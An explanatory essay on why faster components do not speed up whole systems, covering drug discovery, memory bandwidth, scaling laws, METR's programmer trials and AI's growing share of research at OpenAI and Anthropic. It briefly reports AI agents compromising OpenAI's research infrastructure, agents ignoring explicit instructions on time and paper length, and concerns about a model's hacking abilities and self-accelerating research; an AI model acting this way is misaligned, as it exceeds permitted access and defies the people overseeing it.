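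Scannell and Bosley think the main constraint is the quality of the cell and animal tests researchers use to choose which drugs to try on people. A test has high predictive validity if it ranks drugs in much the same order as trials in patients would. Scannell and Bosley measure this as a correlation, where 0 means the test is useless and 1 means it is perfect. In their simulated searches for rare successful drugs, raising the correlation by 0.1, for example from 0.4 to 0.5, often helped more than testing ten times as many molecules.

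In one simulation, drug candidates had to pass four tests in a row. When the tests correlated at 0.9 with each other and with the final result, researchers had to screen 22 candidates for each real success, and 9 percent of the drugs they selected failed. At a correlation of 0.3, they had to screen about 739 candidates per success, and 52 percent of the drugs they selected failed. Speeding up a test without correcting its flaws therefore mostly produces wrong answers sooner.

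But a bottleneck alone cannot explain a hundredfold fall. When the software team speeds up a step that isn't the bottleneck, its output stays the same. Something else must have become worse or more demanding. Scannell and Bosley suggest that the best tests became redundant because they worked. Good animal tests for bacterial infections, for example, helped researchers find effective antibiotics. Once the patents on those drugs expired, cheap copies left little profit in finding more, and companies moved on to diseases such as advanced Alzheimer's, for which the tests are poor.

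Scannell's *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D* gives even more weight to those cheap copies. They now fill over 90 percent of US prescriptions, and a new drug usually has to be better than they are to be worth its price. That would make research less rewarding even if the tests were as good as ever. Companies were also spending more per drug, but regulators continued to approve 20 to 30 new drugs a year until about 2010.

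The drug industry's productivity has risen modestly since 2010, although each new drug now tends to serve fewer patients. One reason for the rise is that genetic methods have helped researchers develop better tests for some rare diseases with a simple genetic cause, which fits the view that tests are the limiting part. Scannell expected AI to have only a modest effect on the industry in the near term, because it had helped most with steps, such as chemistry, that were rarely the bottleneck.

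### The memory wall

A processor can do arithmetic only on data that has arrived from memory. *AI and Memory Wall* (2024) reports that the peak arithmetic speed of hardware rose about 60,000-fold over 20 years. Memory bandwidth, the amount of data that memory can deliver each second, rose only about 100-fold, and the bandwidth of connections between chips rose about 30-fold. To keep a processor as busy as before, a program must therefore do about 600 times as much arithmetic on each piece of data it fetches from memory. Engineers call this gap the memory wall.

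The gap matters a lot for language models, which write text in pieces called tokens, each about the length of a short word. In the simplest setup, a chip reads all of a model's parameters from memory for every token but does very little arithmetic with each parameter. Suppose the parameters take up 100 gigabytes and the memory delivers 5,000 gigabytes a second. The chip can then read the model 50 times a second, so it can write at most 50 tokens a second for one user, no matter how fast it does arithmetic.

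Engineers can double this limit by storing each parameter in half the space. They can also serve many users at once. If the chip writes a token for each of 30 users every time it reads the model, it produces 1,500 tokens a second in total. But it also has to store a record of every conversation, and these records can take up as much memory as the model itself, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026). The limit can then move from the memory's speed to its capacity.

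A newer generation of memory chips, HBM4, also helps by doubling the width of the connection that carries data to the processor. Even so, *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* concludes that future gains will come more from moving less data than from doing arithmetic faster. When a model is too large for one chip, it is split across several that have to exchange data. *AI+HW 2035* (2026) warns that the connections and coordination between chips then become the dominant constraint.

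The extra arithmetic speed was still very useful. During training, a chip processes many tokens at once, so it does far more work with each parameter it reads. Programs that could reuse data in this way gained much more from faster processors than programs that couldn't.

### Why some limits last

A bottleneck can help people decide what to improve. Rosenberg points out that businesses always want to cut costs, but engineers can't work out where to start from that general wish, as they can from an imbalance between parts. In 1900 Frederick Taylor and his associates showed a new steel for cutting tools that could make heavy cuts in hard metal at 80 to 100 feet a minute, up from a previous maximum of 18 to 22. Existing machines could not withstand the strain, so over the next decade manufacturers redesigned the frames, drives and controls. Some of the new parts went well beyond what the steel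 required, such as controls that let operators change speed by moving a lever.

The historian Thomas Hughes saw the same pattern in electric power. He called a part that holds back the rest of a system a "reverse salient", after a bulge in a military front line. Thomas Edison could not develop electric lighting as a whole until the filaments in the lamps lasted longer. In *We Get the Technology We Deserve*, a 1985 interview in American Heritage, Hughes said "bottleneck" was too rigid a word for a front that advances in some places and falls back in others. Such problems attracted many independent inventors, as *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system* (2020) describes, so progress did not depend on any one of them.

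But people can't always solve an obvious problem. In the sixteenth century, armorers tried to protect soldiers from guns and failed, because armor thick enough to stop a bullet was too heavy to wear. Farmers could see what was wrong with their crops, but many solutions had to wait for specialists in genetics and soil chemistry. Rosenberg cautions that historical examples prove nothing by themselves. Examples from successful industries may make bottlenecks look easier to overcome than they usually are.

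In drug discovery, companies have known for years that their tests are weak, but they have little incentive to improve them. A company can patent a new molecule, but if it develops a better test and uses it to discover how to treat a disease, competitors can copy the approach once early trials show that it works. Scannell reports that about 1,500 cancer drugs were in human trials in 2018, chosen with tests that nearly everyone involved considered inadequate.

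If someone develops better tests, decades of cheaper chemistry and faster screening could quickly become much more valuable. In Scannell and Bosley's simulations, screening more molecules does almost nothing when the tests are very poor but helps a great deal when they are good. In the same way, faster testing and reviewing would help the software team once writing the code caught up.

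## Why do more capable AI models not bring proportionally better results?

Developers can improve a language model by giving it more parameters or training it on more text, but increasing one while the other stays fixed brings smaller and smaller gains. Researchers measure these gains with the model's loss, which is higher the worse the model predicts the next token of a text. No model can reach a loss of zero on ordinary text, because the preceding words don't always determine which word a writer will choose next.

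Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text. They fitted this formula to the results:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. The other two terms are the extra loss from limited parameters and limited data. The published constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

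The team also trained a model called Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. For these values, the formula gives about 0.08 of extra loss from limited parameters and 0.16 from limited data. Unlimited parameters would therefore have lowered the loss only from 1.94 to 1.85. The terms add up like the steps in Amdahl's law, so removing one leaves the other unchanged.

But those constants were inaccurate. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) refitted the formula to about 240 of the training runs, reconstructed from a published graph. It found that the original team's software had stopped before reaching the best fit, and that rounding had made the published values less accurate. With the new constants, limited data adds only about 0.075 to the loss, roughly the same as limited parameters. Chinchilla therefore had no clear bottleneck, as expected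 of a model designed to get the lowest loss from a fixed amount of compute.

The correction did not change the main advice, which is that developers with more compute should increase parameters and data in about equal proportion, with roughly 20 tokens per parameter. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) reached the same conclusion.

Before 2022, developers mostly made models larger while training them on about the same amount of data. Gopher, for example, had 280 billion parameters but was trained on only 300 billion tokens. With the corrected constants, its limited number of parameters added about 0.05 to its loss, and its limited data added about 0.13. Chinchilla was trained with the same amount of compute as Gopher, but it was a quarter of the size and used more than four times the data. It beat Gopher on a wide range of tests.

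Returns diminish even when parameters and data grow together. Increasing both tenfold takes about 100 times as much compute. Starting from Chinchilla, that would lower the loss by about 0.09, and another hundredfold increase in compute would lower it by only 0.04. However, a small drop in loss may make a model much more useful for a difficult task. The formula also leaves out the later training that has brought much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics.

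### Training when data is scarce

*Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha et al., 2025) cites estimates that the text on the web grows by about 3 percent a year, while the compute used for pre-training, the first stage of training, grows fourfold a year. Developers can reuse the same text, but models learn less from each pass. According to *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026), a 2023 study found that training on the same text about four times worked almost as well as using fresh text, and that repetition stopped bringing further gains at 40 passes.

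Repeating the same training text too many times can make a model worse. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) compared models trained on repeated text with models trained on fresh text. A second pass through the same text helped nearly as much as new text. But with only 500 million different tokens, the paper's fitted formula gave the lowest loss for a model with 164 million parameters and about five passes. Using more compute than that raised the loss, whether through a larger model or more passes. The model was overfitting, which means it was learning the particular texts it had seen instead of patterns that apply to other texts.

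Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, also tried having another model paraphrase the text. The benefits of both repetition and paraphrasing leveled off. Qin and colleagues find that repetition works worse when a model has more data per parameter, while Chai and Xiong find that it works better and argue that the opposite result depends on how Qin's team inferred the value of repeated text. Both teams used models far smaller than commercial ones, so the exact limits they found may not carry over.

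Better training methods can raise the limit that scarce data puts on a model's performance. Kim and colleagues trained models on only 200 million tokens. With the usual method, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. When the team made the penalty on large parameter values about 30 times stronger than normal, larger models again did better than smaller ones. Averaging the predictions of several separately trained models helped further. The usual method would have needed about five times as much data to match the best combination. Even with these improvements, the loss approached a floor that more compute could not lower.

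### Fitting AI into a workflow

The benefit of a better AI model also depends on the rest of the job. In the chained-task model of Demirer and colleagues, described earlier, a person checks AI's work, and AI starts again after each failure. If each attempt takes t minutes to instruct and check, and succeeds with probability q, the step takes t/q minutes on average.

In one of their examples, a job has three steps:

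| | Minutes by hand | Minutes to instruct and check AI once | AI success rate | Average minutes with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First step | 25 | 25 | 95% | 26.3 |
| Second step | 6 | 3.5 | 30% | 11.7 |
| Third step | 8 | 4 | 90% | 4.4 |

If a manager considers each step separately, only the third should go to AI, and the job takes 35.4 minutes. AI can also do all three in a row while a person checks only the end result. All three steps succeed together about 26 percent of the time, so the person needs about 3.9 attempts at 4 minutes each, or 15.6 minutes. The second step is worth giving to AI, even though AI usually fails at it, because doing it by hand would interrupt the sequence of AI steps.

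This calculation assumes that checking the final result reveals any earlier mistake and takes no longer than checking the last step alone. But someone reading a finished report may not notice that the figures came from the wrong file. The real gain could then be much smaller.

The order of the steps also affects how much time AI saves. In another example from Demirer and colleagues, a job has two steps that AI does fairly well and two that it does badly. If the two kinds alternate, AI saves no time, and the job takes 28 minutes by hand. If the two steps that suit AI are next to each other, AI can do both with one check, and the job takes about 24 minutes. Demirer and colleagues also found signs of this in real business processes. Among processes with the same share of steps that suited AI, people tended to use AI for fewer steps when those steps were more scattered.

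People also lose time when they pass work to each other. A professor could leave cleaning the board to someone with lower pay, but finding that person in the middle of a lecture would take more time than it saved. AI does not necessarily shorten such hand-offs. If it cuts a one-hour step to one minute, but the next worker still needs 30 minutes to learn what was done and why, the total falls from 90 minutes to 31. Making one step sixty times faster therefore makes this part of the job only about three times faster.

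### METR's trial with experienced programmers

In the first half of 2025, METR ran a randomized trial to measure how AI affected real programming work. It recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their open-source projects for about five years on average. The programmers listed 246 tasks that their projects needed, such as fixing errors, which took about two hours each. METR randomly chose whether they could use AI for each task. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

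The programmers took 19 percent longer when they could use AI, which would add about 23 minutes to a two-hour task. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and afterward they believed it had saved them 20 percent. Screen recordings showed that with AI they spent less time writing code and searching for information but more time writing instructions, waiting and reviewing the results.

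Participants in the trial accepted less than 44 percent of the code that AI generated. At a success rate of 44 percent, the formula t/q implies that AI saves time only if instructing it and checking its output once takes less than 44 percent as long as doing the work by hand. That is hard to achieve when people know a project so well that they can often write the code quickly themselves. The trial therefore shows little about beginners or people working on unfamiliar code, and the models it tested are long out of date.

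METR started a second experiment in August 2025 and published the results in February 2026. Programmers from the first trial now took an estimated 18 percent less time with AI, and new recruits took 4 percent less. Neither estimate was precise enough to rule out that AI had no effect, but both probably understated the time saved. Many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, so some refused to take part and others held back tasks they wanted to use it for. In a briefing, Rosa Del Mar (2026) notes that this reluctance also made the trial harder to repeat.

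By late 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. This does not contradict the trial, because the estimate measures a whole company's progress rather than how quickly programmers finish tasks. But it shows that a slowdown measured in early 2025 is a poor guide to what later models can do.

### Benchmark tasks and real work

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for comparing AI models. METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, is the length of the tasks a model can complete with a given success rate, usually 50 or 80 percent. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person takes. Time horizons have grown exponentially for years, so some forecasters have extended the trend to predict when AI will be able to do months or years of work on its own.

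Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared such benchmark-based estimates with data from inside OpenAI and Google on the research tasks their staff gave to AI. At 80 percent success, the estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI observed and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best models of September 2026, the benchmark trend gave a horizon of 26.7 hours, which Naam puts at 133 times OpenAI's estimate and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply real horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

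There are several reasons to doubt the size of this gap. Naam had no METR measurements for these models and inferred their horizons from a general score that combines many benchmarks. Anthropic, which has not published comparable data, may be far ahead of the other two companies. And some of the tasks that staff give to AI may be impossible for anyone. If a quarter of them are, no model can reach an 80 percent success rate.

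The choice of an 80 percent success threshold also makes a big difference. OpenAI reported that its agents completed an estimated 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, so their horizon at 50 percent success is probably closer to two hours than to 12 minutes.

METR's measurements are also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated them with more realistic assumptions about how long people take. The rate of growth hardly changed, but a consistent error in the human times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. An error of that size in the benchmarks' favor would reduce Naam's ratio from 33 to about 14, which is still a large gap.

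Other evidence suggests that horizons can understate what AI can do. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Cotra, 2026) points out that agents have written a web browser and a compiler (a program that translates code into a form a computer can run), each of which would take a person weeks or months. These jobs had very clear specifications, which may explain why AI did so much better on them than on the tasks inside OpenAI and Google.

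Benchmarks favor clear tasks because a program has to grade the answers. Developers can also use automatic grading to train their models, so AI improves fastest on the work that is easiest to test. But code can pass a test without being good enough to use. According to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), software maintainers rejected half of the AI-written changes that had passed SWE-bench, a popular programming benchmark, because the code was poor quality or broke the project's conventions.

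In November 2026, METR published results on longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Some abilities were still growing exponentially, but the models were weaker on tasks that required judgment. When METR asked them to design new tests for AI, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

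### What intelligence has to wait for

Even an AI with excellent judgment would often have to wait for something else. In the 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei suggests that economists study the "marginal returns to intelligence", or how much more people could achieve if intelligence increased and everything else stayed the same. Economists already study the marginal returns to labor and capital.

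Amodei lists five things that can limit the value of intelligence:

- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells and animals grow at their own pace, so an experiment on them can take months however quickly a scientist thinks.
- **Data.** Physicists have many theories about particles but too few measurements to choose between them.
- **Complexity.** Some systems are chaotic, which means that tiny differences at the start grow until prediction becomes impossible.
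- **People.** Laws, clinical trials and public opposition can slow down or stop a technology that already works.
- **The laws of physics.** Nothing can travel faster than light, for example.

Intelligence can get around some of these limits over time. A biologist might find a way to learn from cells in a dish what once required animal experiments, and a better instrument can produce more data. Amodei therefore expects the other inputs to limit progress heavily at first, then gradually less, although some limits will never go away.

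Progress could still be very fast. Amodei guesses that powerful AI could help biologists make 50 to 100 years' worth of progress in 5 to 10 years, about ten times the normal pace. The AI he imagines is millions of copies of a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner. His guess rests on the view that a small number of discoveries drive much of the progress in biology. But in drug development, as described earlier, researchers greatly sped up many steps and still got fewer drugs for their money.

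### Why mathematics was different

Mathematics has few of these limits. A mathematician doesn't wait for cells to grow or for a factory to deliver parts, and the main scarce input is thought. Computers can also check proofs written in a formal language. If AI brings large gains anywhere, it should do so in mathematics.

In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars each. The proof shows that the equations describing how fluids flow can produce infinite speeds, even when the force acting on the fluid is smooth. Live Science reported that month that about 10,000 agents found the proof in 88 hours. That is 880,000 hours of work, or about 100 years for a single agent running without a break.

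Credit for the result is disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about unpublished work he had done with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, the 88 hours leave out some of the most important thinking, but they would still show that agents can turn an approach into a complete proof very quickly.

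Using so many agents helps because their attempts can be checked automatically. Suppose each attempt at a proof has an independent 1 in 2,000 chance of success. A single attempt will almost certainly fail, but the chance that at least one of 10,000 succeeds is over 99 percent. A search like this needs only one success, unlike a chain of steps, where one failure can ruin the result. But if a mathematician had to spend a day checking each attempt, the mathematician would become the bottleneck, because checking all 10,000 would take more than 27 years.

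Until recently, writing proofs that a computer could check took people a great deal of work. AI has made that step faster too. In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which mathematicians had proved in the 1990s. Dozens of AI agents under one researcher wrote it in 11 days. People still have to choose problems and confirm that the formal statement means what they intended, but they can do this once for a very large amount of work by agents.

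A few other fields have the same features. Anyone can run two versions of a program and see which is faster, so AI can try thousands of changes and keep the ones that help. A method for breaking a cipher is also easy to check if someone can run it on an example. Ordinary software is a partial match, because a computer can test whether a program works but not whether other people will find it easy to maintain. Weather forecasts are easy to grade, but only after the weather has happened. Drug discovery is a poor match, because the decisive test is a slow, expensive trial in patients.

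Kapoor and Narayanan's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a test in which agents received the main research questions of two unpublished AI papers. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of compute and access to AI models. The researchers who wrote the original papers rejected both results. The agents had proposed some impressive ideas but quickly abandoned them because of experiments that used poor or artificial data. They also left more than half of their budget for using AI models unspent, so a larger budget alone would probably not have helped.

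Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the results. Kapoor and Narayanan are also well-known skeptics of explosive progress, as they acknowledge. But they expect rapid gains in the efficiency of existing AI systems, where a computer can measure each improvement.

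## What limits AI research now that AI does much of the work?

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic published figures on how much AI helps with their own research. One shows a 45-fold rise in code, while another suggests that models are improving about twice as fast as before. The figures measure different stages of research. Code and hours of agent work are inputs, finished tasks and experiments are intermediate steps, and the improvement in the next model is the result. A company can increase its inputs enormously without improving its models much faster.

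### Inputs: agent hours and code

Until June 2026, the agents in OpenAI's research organization worked fewer total hours than its people did. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays per workday of human labor, according to OpenAI's September report, *Research acceleration* (2026). By November, when OpenAI published a second report, subtitled *The jagged frontier*, the average was 5.7 agent workdays per researcher per day, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

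The median researcher's daily AI spending also rose, from more than $600 at list prices in mid-August to $2,400 in October. The heaviest users reached $23,000 a day, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). But an agent can run for eight hours on an idea that leads nowhere, so hours and dollars don't measure how much useful research the agents did.

Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code that staff merged into the company's codebase as of May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. In an October 2026 securities filing, Anthropic reported that Claude made over 90 percent of code contributions in September. It also reported that each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024.

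One quarter earlier, Anthropic had reported an eightfold increase. Some of the jump may come from counting different code. *When AI builds itself* explains that Anthropic's 80 percent figure covers only merged code, while company leaders' figure of 90 percent or more also included scripts and experiments.

### Why 45 times the code is not 45 times the progress

Suppose an engineer spends 40 percent of the week writing code and the rest deciding what to build, talking to colleagues and checking results. If writing code becomes 45 times as fast and nothing else changes, then by Amdahl's law the engineer works only about 1.6 times as fast overall.

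But then the engineer's output of code should also rise only about 1.6 times, because each new piece of code would need its usual share of the other work. Thomas Kwa of METR makes this point in an analysis of the eightfold figure, though some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions and conclusion. If the other work were a strict bottleneck, this engineer's output of code could rise at most 1.67 times, even if writing code took no time. A 45-fold rise would be possible only if the other work took no more than about 2 percent of an engineer's time in 2024, which is hard to believe.

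So engineers must be doing less of the other work per line of code, or writing code that was not worth the effort before. In April 2026, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes that reduced one type of error a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Anthropic would probably never have assigned someone to the job for that long, so the fixes, though useful, were worth less than four years of the work engineers normally choose.

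This change in what people work on also distorts their estimates of how much AI helps them. When Anthropic polled 130 research employees in March 2026, the median answer was that AI let them produce about four times as much, which the company thinks is somewhat too high. *My picture of the present in AI* (2026), an essay of informed guesses about the state of AI in April, recommends asking people how much faster they would have to work without AI to be just as happy. It estimates that the answer for engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic was about 1.6 times. If people instead consider how much longer their current work would take without AI, the answer might be anywhere from 3 to 20 times.

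OpenAI asked 101 people something closer to the recommended question. The median respondent said they would give up 40 percent of their team in exchange for three months of access to the best agents. If that is the most they would give up, six people with agents are worth as much as ten without, so agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive.

The essay's estimate for overall AI progress was much lower, at 1.15 to 1.2 times the pace without AI. Engineering is only part of the labor in AI research, and developing better algorithms takes compute for experiments as well as labor. Better algorithms account for perhaps 60 to 80 percent of progress, and the rest comes from larger training runs and more spending on data.

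### Steps: tasks and experiments

OpenAI's agents now succeed much more often at the tasks researchers give them. Between March and October 2026, their success rate without help rose from 23 to 46 percent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks that would take four to eight hours. Researchers also changed which tasks they delegated, so some of the improvement may come from choosing more suitable ones.

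The averages combine kinds of work with very different success rates. Agents succeeded on 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25 percent of tasks that involved writing inference code, which runs a model after training. A research project that needs new inference code will still need a skilled engineer, even if agents monitor the training well.

Agents can also take up a person's time even when they succeed at a task. In OpenAI's September data, people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. Suppose each agent needs 15 minutes of attention for every two hours it runs. One researcher can then keep at most eight agents busy, even if the company can afford a hundred. To use more, the researcher needs agents that need less attention.

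OpenAI's researchers are running more experiments too. In August 2026, the number per active experimenter was the highest since the company began tracking it in January 2025. OpenAI links this to greater use of its coding agent, Codex, but notes that its compute also grew significantly over the period. We therefore can't tell from this increase how many experiments the agents made possible.

Troubleshooting experiments has become less of a bottleneck. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours to help researchers whose experiments had broken down. Attendance fell during 2026 as agents took over the troubleshooting, and one team stopped holding the sessions so it could work on other improvements.

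Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduces an index of automation, meant to measure AI's role across all of the company's research and development. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), describes the index in detail. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from internal records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026 and sorted them into categories. One copy of Claude studied how staff carried out each kind of task, and another rated how much of it AI did.

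By this measure, Claude led 26 percent of the work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervises. Claude led or collaborated on more than 90 percent of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously.

The index relies partly on Claude's estimates of its own contribution. The index also weights tasks by the time people spend on them, so a ten-minute decision that determines a month of experiments counts for very little. Even if Claude did its 26 percent of the work instantly, research would be only about 35 percent faster unless the rest also sped up.

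### Results: how fast models improve

The *Epoch Capabilities Index*, from the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into a single score so that models can be compared over time. Anthropic keeps its own version, which METR used in the 2026 assessment described earlier. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic for that assessment and interviewed about 15 employees.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

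When METR included models from all developers, the speedup fell to 1.4 times. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later improvement, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

METR's rough guess is that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thinks other factors probably contributed in late 2025. Nobody ran a controlled experiment. Progress has also sped up before without much help from AI. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best models began improving about 90 percent faster in April 2024, when Claude still wrote very little of Anthropic's code. Epoch AI notes that this roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps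 before answering.

METR's figures are also well above the April essay's estimate of 1.15 to 1.2 times, possibly because AI's contribution grew quickly after April. The essay appeared before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a much more capable model. It also estimated overall progress, while METR's figures cover only well-defined tasks, where AI improves fastest.

Whether the speedup is slightly below or slightly above a doubling matters in practice because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Anthropic crosses it when capabilities improve twice as fast as their fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In the public version of an August 2026 report, Anthropic said that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), in the private version Anthropic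 put its central estimate just below 2 and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated that one of its indicators implied a speedup of 1.97.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic has told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra concludes from METR's assessment that Anthropic has already reached dramatic acceleration. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

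### Choosing directions and judging results

OpenAI expects that the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of its researchers' time and become the important bottlenecks. It reports that people still set research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. High-level planning made up a tiny fraction of the text its agents produced between January and August 2026. On its own, this is weak evidence that the agents do little planning, because a good plan can be one sentence long.

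AI does much better when someone has already turned the goal into a score. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a group of agents an open problem in AI safety: how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's judgments. A score of 0 percent meant matching the weak model, and 100 percent meant matching a strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers reached about 23 percent in a week. The agents designed their own experiments and reached 97 percent, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of compute. But people had chosen the problem and the score, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

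Anthropic also tested research judgment more directly. It collected 129 moments from real work sessions in which a researcher had pursued an unhelpful direction. It showed models only the work up to that point and asked them what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which knew how the session had ended, then judged each suggestion against the researcher's choice. It preferred the suggestions of the best model of November 2025 51 percent of the time, and those of Mythos Preview, in April 2026, 64 percent of the time.

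The researchers had made poor choices in all of those moments, which favored the models. In a separate set of 127 moments where the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions won only about 20 percent of the time. A researcher might therefore benefit from a second opinion when stuck, but would usually do worse by always following the model's advice.

The outside test by Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues shows what can go wrong when agents work without a score. The researchers gave agents the research questions of two unpublished papers. They call this a shadow evaluation because the agents take on a study that people have already done. Both agents gave up their most ambitious goals within a day and never fundamentally changed their approach after that. They also ignored explicit instructions about how much time to spend exploring and how long the papers should be.

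In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kapoor and Narayanan report that AI reviewers raised many of the problems that human experts later found in the agents' work. The agents responded by adding caveats to their results instead of trying something else. The coauthors disagree about why. Some think the agents lacked creativity, while others think they got locked into an early conclusion. If the second group is right, better software for managing the agents might solve part of the problem without a better model.

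People's advantage over AI may not last. OpenAI researchers credited humans with a sample of the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said Codex had helped produce key insights for training its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" of keeping an edge in ideas. Anthropic researchers told METR they had seen early signs that AI might soon make major contributions, without help, to the most important parts of training.

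Anthropic also argues that progress may not depend much on exceptional judgment. Major new ideas arrive years apart, and most of the work in between is scaling something up, finding what breaks and fixing it. Even if people still chose every research direction, each person could direct far more work. Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that improving whatever a computer can score will lead to broad self-improvement. Whether the gains can sustain themselves also depends on how quickly the remaining problems get harder.

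### Reviewing the work

Anthropic reports that human code review became a new bottleneck as its staff produced more code, and that employees now have far more ideas and tools than the company can pursue.

Automated review can take over some of this work. Anthropic now has Claude check proposed code changes before staff merge them. When the company ran this check on past changes, it found that Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on its website. The engineers who wrote the code had missed these bugs, but Claude would still have let the other two-thirds through.

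OpenAI's mathematical work shows how much checking a burst of AI research can require. On October 6, 2026, the company released a large set of results from an internal model. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had undermined one argument and the work that depended on it. It revised 14 others that day and made more corrections later in the month. Mathematics is one of the easiest subjects to check, whereas researchers who build an error into a new training method may need another expensive experiment to discover it.

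Even so, companies may want to keep some slow human review as a safeguard.

### How compute moved when OpenAI restricted Astra

OpenAI also expects compute to become a more important limit as other bottlenecks ease. In the summer of 2026, safety restrictions on its Astra models showed how quickly a company can redirect its chips.

The restrictions affected reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives a reward when it succeeds. On July 20, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the service that provided isolated environments for training, then restored it with much stricter rules. Compute for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams adapted. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Between July 20 and August 6, it used most of the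 chips still assigned to Astra's reinforcement learning to test safety and security improvements.

On August 7, after early evidence that Astra might have critical hacking abilities, OpenAI announced further internal restrictions that allowed researchers to run Astra only in more secure environments. Over the next week, the number of chips assigned to Astra models fell by another 59.2 percent. The number assigned to other models rose by 17.2 percent, which made up for about 85 percent of the chips that Astra lost.

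These percentages imply that Astra had been using about a quarter of the chips in the workloads OpenAI analyzed. For every 1,000 chips, the change would have looked roughly like this:

| | Before | A week later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra models | 255 | 104 | −151 |
| Other models | 745 | 873 | +128 |
| Total | 1,000 | 977 | −23 |

Researchers similarly said they had found other uses for the compute that the new rules kept them from using on Astra, so they evidently had other experiments worth running. If they had been short of ideas or people instead, many of the chips would have sat idle.

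The total number of chips in use hardly changed, but the research may still have slowed. Researchers may learn less about the next model from experiments on an older or smaller one, and OpenAI did not measure how much the switch slowed their work. The figures also cover only one week, after the July restrictions had already disrupted Astra's training.

In July OpenAI closed a service that much of its reinforcement learning depended on, and total compute for that training fell. Its August rules restricted one class of models, and researchers switched to others. A company or government that wants to slow AI research by restricting a particular model therefore also has to consider what else researchers will do with the chips. OpenAI similarly argues that debates about the pace of AI should cover how companies use the compute that new controls free up.

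## When can self-improving AI accelerate despite bottlenecks?

The mathematician I. J. Good gave the classic argument for an intelligence explosion in 1965. It has four steps:

1. An "ultraintelligent" machine would far surpass any person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

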